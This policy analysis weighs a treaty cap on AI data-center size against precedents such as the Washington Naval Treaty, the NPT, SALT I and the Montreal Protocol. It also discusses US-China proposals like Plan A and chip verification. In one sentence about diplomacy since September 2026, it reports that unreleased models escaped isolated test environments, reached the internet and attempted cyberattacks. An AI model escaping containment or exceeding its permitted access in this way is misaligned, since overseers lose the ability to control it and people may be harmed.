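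Better algorithms could matter even more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop, so these figures overstate the contribution of algorithms. Still, a developer a year ahead of its rivals in algorithms could have an advantage larger than the five-to-one difference in site size between A and B at the start of the example. A cap might increase the value of that lead, because rivals could no longer make up for weaker algorithms by building a site above the cap.

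Skilled staff are part of the same advantage. Li and colleagues built a program that searches for the best way to divide a training job among sites, and in their tests it made training up to 65 percent faster than Meta's existing setup. Two countries with identical sites could get very different results if only one had engineers who could do this kind of work.

However, leads in methods are easier to lose than leads in buildings. Google and Meta have published their techniques for training across sites, so developers in any country can read them. Staff can also move between companies and countries. A follower with a site at the ceiling could use borrowed methods straight away, while one limited to 200 MW by an exemption would have to apply them with a fifth of the power.

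A cap would also limit one source of the leaders' progress. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and larger sites have helped make that possible. Under a cap, the leaders would need more sites, longer runs or better chips to keep up that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the largest site has grown. The gap between the biggest sites and the rest of the industry has therefore been widening, and a uniform cap would stop that even if it left the leading country with most of the world's chips.

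## What happened when earlier treaties started from existing holdings?

Exempting existing sites and freezing national totals are the two rules most likely to preserve a lead, and both have precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers at unequal numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal totals for battleships and limited the size of each new one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 based each country's cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals on its 1986 use. Of the four, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty still has its original unequal terms.

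### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had battleship programs that none of them could easily afford. They met in Washington on 12 November 1921, together with France and Italy, and signed a treaty three months later. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), names the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each country could keep. It also sets a ceiling for each fleet once new ships had replaced the old ones, in the ratio 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan.

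| Country | Ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Later ceiling | Largest permitted ships that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 15 |
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |

France and Italy had ceilings of 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. With a few exceptions, no country could start building one for ten years, and after that only to replace a ship at least 20 years old.

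The ratio was slightly better for Japan than the existing balance. When the talks began, Japan had 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States and an economy 18 percent as large, according to the reference article *Washington Naval Treaty*. Even so, the Japanese delegation was divided. Katō Kanji, president of the Naval Staff College, believed war with the United States was inevitable and wanted 70 percent, because American industry could build ships almost without limit. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, thought America's industrial capacity was a reason to sign. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he recognized Japan could gain from a deal that made the Americans shrink their fleet.

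Japan also got a freeze on bases in the western Pacific. The United States agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain agreed to the same for Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar limits on several of its islands. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would therefore have had no strong base nearby, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer at home.

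The size limit had exceptions from the start. Britain kept *Hood*, which was already in service at 41,200 tons. Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, which it considered finished but the Americans did not. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the compromise let the United States complete two ships that were over 90 percent built and let Britain, which had none under construction, build two new ones. The dispute over *Mutsu*, a ship of 33,800 tons, thus led to four more ships totaling up to 135,000 tons, although the countries scrapped older ships in exchange. Negotiators arguing over half-built AI sites could easily reach a similar deal.

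The exemptions were temporary, because ships wear out and *Hood*'s eventual replacement would have had to stay under 35,000 tons. A country could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old ship, but in most cases could not improve its side armor or main guns. An AI treaty could copy this rule by letting an oversized site keep running but forbidding its owner to install newer chips. Because AI chips become outdated so quickly, the exemption would lose its value much faster than *Hood*'s did.

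The closest precedent for a cap on site size is the Washington Naval Treaty's rule for cruisers, which were smaller warships. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons, but a country could build as many as it liked. Navies built cruisers right up to the limit and competed on numbers until a second treaty in 1930 added national totals. A cap on site size with no national total could have the same result.

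The limits applied to ships built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a member. An American shipyard could not build an oversized battleship for a foreign navy, and an American company could not have one built abroad for the US Navy. Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover a site if either the country hosting it or the country that ordered it were a member.

The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and notice from any member would end it for all five. The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936. But the ratio had become deeply unpopular in the Japanese navy. In 1934 Japan demanded the same upper limit for every country, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice that December, and the limits lapsed two years later.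 In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

Governments owned the battleships and saved public money by giving them up. The owner of an AI site would lose income from customers and the use of expensive hardware. A ten-year pause was practical for ships that lasted 20 years or more, but the same pause would span several generations of AI chips.

### Nuclear weapons: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

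The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The treaty did not limit how many weapons those five could have, but every other member had to promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections.

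The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 18 months after its cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, so no country could rush to test a bomb in time. China qualified because it had first tested one in October 1964. India, which had fought a war with China in 1962, had not tested one and did not qualify.

India objected that the treaty was discriminatory, because it put firm duties on countries without nuclear weapons and very few on countries with them. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, India was one of 21 countries to abstain. Brazil and Argentina also abstained, according to the list of votes published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, and so did France, even though the cut-off date worked in its favor. India has never joined. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, after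 the cut-off, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, which each of the five recognized nuclear powers can block.

Countries without weapons got several things in return:

- Members have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the more advanced ones agreed to help the others use it.
- All members, including the five, undertook to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.
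- The UN Security Council passed a resolution on helping members threatened with nuclear weapons.
- The treaty would last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it.

The promise to negotiate disarmament had no deadline, and the five still have their weapons. Yet about 190 countries eventually joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, probably mainly because most of them gave up little. Few were close to building a bomb, many had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and each gained some assurance that its neighbors would not build one either. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the treaty is one reason the number is not higher.

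A similar rule for AI would divide countries by the size of their largest site on a given day. With a threshold of 1,000 MW and a date in early December 2026, the United States would be the only "large-site state". With a threshold of 200 MW, China and Malaysia would also qualify, and Malaysia would gain a permanent privilege because of a site whose chip owner is unknown. A nuclear test is also a much clearer dividing line than a rough satellite estimate of a site's power.

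It would be hard to offer the same bargain for AI sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could ban weapons while promising access to power reactors because the two are different things. A large AI site can train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next. A country that gave up large sites would therefore give up something commercially useful, which most members of the treaty did not have to do.

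### Missile launchers: SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of long-range ballistic missile launchers on land and on submarines for five years. The numbers below come from Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
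| Launchers on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Launchers on submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |

A country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by dismantling an older launcher for each one it added. These trades could not increase its total, so the Soviet Union would keep 38 percent more launchers than the United States throughout.

The Soviet figure for land launchers was an American estimate that included launchers still under construction. The agreement itself gives no number for them. According to the text in FAS's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (1972), the two countries undertook not to start any more after 1 July 1972, and to let each other finish those already under way. Each side could check this by satellite, since building a silo starts with a large excavation. AI negotiators could use the same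 approach, because it is much easier to see whether someone has broken ground on a new site than to agree on the capacity of an old one.

The United States accepted the lower numbers partly because the freeze stopped a Soviet buildup and ruled out almost nothing the Americans had planned. The United States had added no missile launchers since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based ones a year, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, estimates that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, instead of the 62 allowed.

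The United States also had more warheads, more accurate missiles and a stronger bomber force, none of which the agreement limited. The Soviet Union complained that the submarines of America's NATO allies were a further advantage, and claimed a right to add submarines of its own if the allies did. The American delegation rejected the claim, and the two sides signed without settling the dispute.

Many US senators disliked the unequal numbers. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces below the Soviet level. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) calls this a clever tactic. Jackson knew SALT I would pass, so he set a standard for judging its successor. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972, and Congress approved the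 agreement later that month.

The next round of talks produced equal limits. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, the official Pentagon history, describes three options American officials considered for a common total of missile launchers and bombers: about 2,200 (the American level), 2,500 (the Soviet level), or a reduction to about 1,500. They expected the Soviet level to be the easiest to negotiate. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on 2,400 each, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. By the earlier figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 100 and the United States could have added about 200. A uniform ceiling near the size of the largest AI sites would have the same appeal, because the leading country would have to give up very little. The two countries signed SALT II in 1979,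 but the United States never ratified it. Both sides still largely kept to the SALT I limits after those limits expired in 1977.

The freeze did not stop the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the freeze did not limit the number of warheads, so both countries could expand their forces by fitting several warheads to each missile. Better chips would let countries get around a cap in megawatts in the same way.

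SALT I had only two parties, and they owned all the launchers it covered. Each was ahead in some respect, so each could regard the result as roughly balanced. AI sites lack that balance because the United States leads in size, number and chips, and a freeze would interrupt its building program rather than a rival's.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the only one of the four that mainly restricted private companies making ordinary products. Its first target was CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The 1987 rules, in UNEP's *Article 2*, capped each industrial country's annual use of the main CFCs at its 1986 level. The cap was to fall to 80 percent of that level in mid-1993 and 50 percent in mid-1998. A country that had used more CFCs in 1986 could therefore keep using more than others.

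The rules also let a country add an unfinished plant's output to its 1986 production if the plant was under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the protocol. The plant also had to be in national legislation before 1987 and finished by the end of 1990, and the country's use had to stay below 0.5 kg per person. The clause suited the Soviet Union, which had new plants in its five-year plan. An AI treaty could set similar tests for unfinished sites, but it would need a deadline much shorter than three years because the largest sites grow so fast.

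According to UNEP's *Article 5*, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay every step by ten years and increase their use up to that level in the meantime. Their baseline would be their average use in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. Basing it on future use gave countries a reason to use more before and during those years, but the per-person limit meant that those already close to it had little to gain.

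The allowance was very large for populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of world production in the early 1970s. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four obeyed the rules.

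China and India still refused to join. Industrial countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs, and the two governments thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. India also feared becoming dependent on foreign companies for the substitutes, and some Indian critics called the protocol "green imperialism". Room to grow was not enough for either country, because both were building industries they would later have to convert at their own expense.

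In London in June 1990, members agreed to create a fund to cover those costs and transfer the substitute technologies on fair terms. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger concludes that they joined mainly because of the payments and the threat of trade restrictions against countries that stayed out. China had export industries to protect. India was more reluctant because two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government hardly knew how to find.

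Members also tightened the targets, and the unequal baselines eventually stopped mattering:

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use in 1986 | Average use in 1995–1997, up to 0.3 kg per person |
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| End of CFC use, with minor exceptions | 1996 | 2010 |

The Multilateral Fund began with $160 million for its first three years. By June 2026 it had approved $4.5 billion in financing, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. Its members are still negotiating over money. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026) reports that the budget for 2027 to 2029 took up most of the first day of talks in Bangkok in July.

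Like AI sites, CFCs were privately owned and commercially useful, but they were easier to give up. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, often to the same customers, and a refrigerator with a new coolant kept food just as cold. No company sells a harmless substitute for a large AI site. Better algorithms come closest, but they would also weaken the cap.

### What made an unequal start acceptable

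The four cases show what the disadvantaged countries got in return for accepting an unequal baseline. Because all four treaties came into force, they can't show how often such a baseline prevents a treaty.

| Treaty | Time limit | Compensation | Security or other shared gain | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | To 1936, then two years' notice | Freeze on Pacific bases | Smaller rival fleets | Very little |
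| Non-Proliferation | 25 years, later removed | Civilian nuclear technology | Fewer nuclear-armed neighbors | None in weapons, plenty in reactors |
| SALT I | Five years | None, but US strengths left uncapped | Halt to the Soviet launcher buildup | Only by trading in old launchers |
| Montreal | None | Fund and substitute technology | Protection of the ozone layer | Ten years, up to 0.3 kg per person |

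Time limits made the unequal treaties easier to sign, but after both the Washington treaty and SALT I, the side with the lower limits demanded equality in the next round. The United States got it and kept negotiating, while Japan was refused and left. Countries with lower limits under an AI treaty would likely make the same demand, probably sooner. Without a cap, the largest site would grow about elevenfold in two years at the recent rate, so the industry could change greatly during even a short agreement.

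Security gains seem to have mattered most in the three arms treaties. Katō Tomosaburō, the American negotiators of 1972 and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all accepted an inferior position because the treaty restrained a country they feared. Whether this would work for AI depends on whether governments see a rival's large sites as a threat and think a cap on site size would reduce it. If a rival could link several smaller sites instead, the cap would reassure governments much less than scrapping battleships did.

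Compensation worked for ozone partly because paying for factories to switch coolants was cheap. Paying for countries to build AI sites, or paying companies to shut them down, would cost much more. Epoch AI estimates that a 1,000 MW site costs roughly $38 billion. At that price, the $4.5 billion that the fund approved in 35 years would pay for about 120 MW.

The Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their use of ozone-depleting chemicals at first, but only up to a limit that would later fall to zero for everyone. A uniform cap on the size of AI sites would be more generous, since latecomers could stay at the size they reached. It would also avoid the complaint that Japan and Jackson shared, because every country would have the same limit from the start. But in 1934 Japan could already build individual ships as large as America's, and it still wanted the right to an equally large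 fleet.

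## Would the United States and China agree to such a cap?

The United States and China are unlikely to agree to a cap on site size soon. Neither government has publicly proposed one, and President Trump opposes global AI regulation. If they did negotiate, a uniform cap near the size of today's largest site would have the best chance, because the United States would not have to close any sites and China could keep building. But China would probably also ask for chips, and American supporters of export controls would resist that.

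### What each country would give up

A cap would constrain the United States first. The table shows how much IT power would exceed each of three possible caps by the end of 2028, based on Epoch AI's projections for individual sites. The highest cap is the current size of Colossus 2.

| Cap per site | American capacity above the cap | Chinese capacity above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,246 MW | About 2,900 MW | None |
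| 1,000 MW | At least 4,100 MW | None |
| 500 MW | At least 7,500 MW | About 200 MW |

The Chinese column covers only the four documented sites above 100 MW. The gigawatt projects of DeepSeek and Z.AI would just fit under a 1,000 MW cap even if each were built at a single site, but Envision's planned 2 GW campus would exceed it.

American companies would lose 2,900 MW under the highest cap. At about $38 billion per 1,000 MW, that capacity would cost roughly $110 billion to build. Earlier this year, the Carnegie Endowment estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so the loss is about a sixth of that year's spending. The companies could put the same chips into smaller sites, so they would mainly lose the option of training on one very large campus, and would have to redesign projects they have already started.

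China would give up much less construction than the United States, but it would have to accept a limit based on an American company's data center. The cap would also leave China with far less total computing capacity. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

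### Would China refuse to stay in second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow the development of more capable AI if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop the threat in exchange for an agreement that both countries slow down. The obvious way to throttle it is to restrict China's access to chips, since China cannot make enough of its own.

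The history of arms control partly supports their premise. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Japan left the naval treaties after the United States and Britain refused it an equal fleet. But Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, when the alternative was a shipbuilding race against a much richer country. How willing a government is to accept a weaker position depends on what it expects to happen without a deal.

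Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, thinks China would gain from an enforced tie because it is currently losing the AI race. His *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds that Chinese leaders share some American worries, including social disruption and the loss of control over AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, questions whether China sees itself as losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising country might see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history.

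Replying to the critique, a member of the Plan A team concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up. The United States would then have more reason to want one, as the country falling behind usually does. If that is right, an agreement is hardest to reach when one side is confident of winning and the other does not believe it is losing.

Because Goldstein and Salib's premise includes the word "permanently," it counts most strongly against exempting existing American sites or freezing national totals. It counts against a uniform ceiling only if American export controls keep China from getting enough chips to reach it.

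The threat of tighter chip controls would work by making it worse for China to have no deal. Suppose a deal would keep Chinese models about six months behind American ones. China would gain little from signing if it expected to stay six months behind anyway, but a lot if it expected tighter controls to put it 18 months behind.

For this to succeed, Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States could carry out the threat and that it would hold back if they agreed. The second is harder to believe, because Washington already restricts chip exports and tightened the rules just before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to continue whatever they sign, they have no reason to make concessions in exchange for relief.

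### The case for widening the American lead

Others want the United States to keep its advantage instead of trading it away. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, argues that democracies should build and maintain a lead over the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic fears the party would use the most capable AI for automated repression, cyberattacks and military advantage. It also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough safety testing.

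The paper treats computing power as the most important part of the lead. A developer with more of it can run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms too. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Anthropic believes that stopping these practices could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

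The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure is in line with Epoch AI's forecast. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing capacity as China's AI sector, roughly double the present ratio.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it competes with Chinese developers and uses chips at the two largest American sites. It would gain from tighter controls on China and lose from a cap on its suppliers' sites, though that does not make its argument wrong.

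The paper doesn't discuss a cap on site size. Someone who accepted its argument could still support a uniform cap, because the United States would still have better chips and more sites. But they would also want to keep the export controls, and with those in place China would gain almost nothing from the cap.

Anthropic wants to restrict China's access to computing in order to stay ahead, while Goldstein and Salib want to use the prospect of restrictions to get an agreement. The United States can't easily do both, because China would gain nothing by making concessions to avoid restrictions that Washington intended to impose anyway.

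Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and says they are most likely to be productive when the American lead is large. A large lead could make China more willing to negotiate, but it could also convince American leaders that they don't need to. IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the lead to gain time while developing the technology to verify an agreement. That would at least leave the United States better prepared to make a deal if it later wanted one.

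### What Plan A would limit

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed proposal for a US-China deal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The deal would work roughly as follows:

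1. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, and developers everywhere pause the training of new models.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They move nearly all chips into licensed data centers that each other's inspectors can visit.
3. Training resumes under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and companies publish their algorithms.
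4. In the mid-2030s, the countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan to build more data centers, partly to supply computing for safety research. A site could be as large as its owner liked if inspectors could see what its chips were doing, which makes the plan very different from a facility cap.

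The plan would treat the United States and China equally mainly by holding both to the same capability ceiling, however much computing each had. Countries would also use a cap-and-trade system for computing to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Alexander explains that growth rates matter because, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years.

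Equal growth rates would still preserve the American lead in computing. If each country's computing doubled every year from its present share, the American total would go from 75 units to 600 in three years and China's from 15 to 120. The ratio would stay at five to one, but the gap would grow from 60 units to 480. Trading permits could change those totals, but China would have to buy them from someone. Negotiators would therefore face another dispute over the baseline when deciding how many permits each country received at first.

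Plan A would also have China build its new data centers in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapsed, each government could quickly seize its rival's chips or force the rival to destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a further safeguard, in which American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Without such measures, a country that left the deal could restart the race with all the computing power it had built up under the deal.

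The critique of Plan A objects that it lacks rules for settling disagreements. In one episode of the plan, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous. The American president phones Xi, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic doubts that governments would give a rival that much power over their economies. A facility cap would leave less to argue about from day to day because its limit would be a number, but negotiators would still have to revise that number as chips and algorithms improved.

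### How much each side would have to trust the other's declarations

Any of these agreements would need an accurate count of existing chips or sites. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would still require trust in each country's initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. He also doubts that monitoring can give a country a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change.

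The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Alexander. The chips they missed could matter more in the United States than in China. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents and the United States has 75 percent of them, missing 1.5 percent of the American total would leave 225,000 unaccounted for, nearly twice the computing capacity of VNET Bayin, China's largest documented site. The same percentage of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China is only 27,000.

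China might therefore want to limit undeclared computing to a fixed amount rather than a percentage of each country's total. Undeclared computing is a smaller problem for a cap on large sites, because a site near 1,000 MW is very hard to hide.

Alexander says the technology to monitor data center activity could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox report that it might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If those estimates are right, money would not be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo's team nevertheless gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance.

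### Slowing down at home first

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives four options for doing so:

- Stop companies from improving their most capable models for a time.
- Require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish.
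- Let companies use AI to help with AI research only if they finished training that AI at least nine months earlier.
- Have outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and require the company to keep that risk below a limit.

All four regulate what companies do with their computing, not the size of their sites. The second would also preserve the American advantage if both countries adopted it. With 5 percent of computing left for improving models, the United States would have 3.75 units and China 0.75, the same five-to-one ratio as before. The limit on the age of models would treat the two countries more equally, though a country with more computing could still run more copies of the permitted models.

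The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in AI capabilities at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so an American pause would slow China too. That would give Washington some time to see whether China also paused. An international deal could hold for years or decades, but it would need much stronger checks. Without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily to show that they were complying.

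The United States could try the same approach with site size. VNET Bayin should reach only 700 MW by late 2027 or early 2028, so an American law limiting sites to 1,246 MW would at first have nearly the same effect as a treaty. Washington could repeal the law if a Chinese site approached that size. But the United States would give up its planned sites without getting anything from China, and would have less to offer in later negotiations.

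### What the two governments have discussed

Diplomacy has moved quickly since September 2026 but has produced few details. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Goldstein and Salib report that the leaders of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls. Shortly before these calls, several unreleased models had escaped isolated test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

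*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks between American and Chinese officials as the countries' first AI dialogue. Trump publicly rejected guardrails on AI at about the same time. Xi arrived in the United States on 23 September, and he and Trump concluded their summit in Washington two days later.

Accounts of the summit differ on how much the leaders settled. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports only an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other. It also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".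 Even a working channel would only help governments respond to incidents, without limiting what either country could build.

Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail, according to Mills. Xi called for AI to stay under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders did agree to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

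Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a specific definition. They remained far apart on regulation that day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The guardrails apparently include a promise about weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the leaders want people involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this would work.

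None of these reports mentions site size or a shared limit on computing. The announced results concern incidents, military decisions and unspecified guardrails, so there is no sign that a facility cap has been on the agenda. The United States has continued to use export controls to withhold computing from China rather than treating it as something both countries should limit.

### Which baselines each side could defend at home

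The next table compares how easily each government could defend five possible baselines to its own officials, companies and public. The judgments are rough and assume that both governments already want some kind of limit.

| Baseline | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sites exempt, lower limit on new ones | Fairly easy: every running site stays | Very hard: only the United States keeps the largest sites |
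| National totals frozen | Hard: the lead stays, but all growth stops | Very hard: China stays far behind |
| Uniform ceiling of 1,246 MW | Possible: nothing closes, and owners can install better chips | Possible: China has room to grow, but less efficient chips |
| Uniform ceiling of 1.475 million H100-equivalents | Harder: a full site cannot gain capacity from better chips | Easier: a less efficient site can use more power |
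| Equal national totals | Very hard: China can catch up while the United States waits | Easy: China gets formal equality |

A uniform ceiling is the only type of baseline that neither government would find very hard to defend. An American president could say that it did not limit the number of American sites or the use of the country's better chips. Chinese leaders could say that it gave China the same rights as the United States and allowed a site more than five times the size of China's largest today. The two governments would probably disagree about how to measure site size, with China preferring H100-equivalents and the United States preferring megawatts.

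Chips would be the hardest part of the bargain, because China could not fill a site of the maximum size without more of them. The United States could offer to sell China a limited number each year for use in declared sites under the cap, with inspectors checking where they went. China would then have a reason to sign, and the United States could stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. But the sales would narrow the American computing lead that Anthropic wants to widen, so the president would have to persuade many supporters of export controls that the cap was worth it.

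American leaders would also need to see larger sites as a danger, not just an economic advantage. More incidents like this summer's could change their view. Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the Plan A team expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election, after which a new administration might try something drastic.

The plan predicts strong opposition from leading AI companies, but their position is now less clear. Besides the calls from three company leaders, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing. But a cap would require some of the same companies to give up half-built sites, which is harder than supporting a slowdown in general.

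China would have to accept inspectors at its largest sites and trust that the United States would not use the inspections mainly to spy. A joint declaration of every site above 200 MW would be a modest first step. It would cover only a few Chinese sites, commit neither country to a limit, and give negotiators better information than satellite estimates do. Scher and colleagues similarly propose building up to their much stricter agreement in stages.

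The United States would find it harder to accept a cap at today's size after the 2028 election than before it. Most of what American companies would give up now is still unfinished or only planned. By 2029, if construction stays on schedule, at least five sites would exceed the cap, and the president would have to ask their owners to switch off working machines.

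## Would countries without large sites accept such a baseline?

Most countries without large sites would probably accept a uniform ceiling near the size of Colossus 2, because few of them could build anything that big in the next several years. They would be much less willing to accept an exemption that let American sites stay larger than anyone else's. The closest real test is an American rule from January 2025 that limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy. Poland objected even though it was using less than a tenth of its allowance.

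### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration announced the rule a week before it left office. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was to have the world's AI run on American technology while keeping adversaries from abusing it. The rule put other countries into three groups:

| Group | Members | Chips they could buy |
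|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027 |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The limit for the middle group was a national total, not a cap on site size. It covered all three years together, so a country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. There were some ways around it:

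- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the limit.
- A government could double its limit by aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.
- A company that met strict security rules and dropped Chinese suppliers of key equipment could have up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027.

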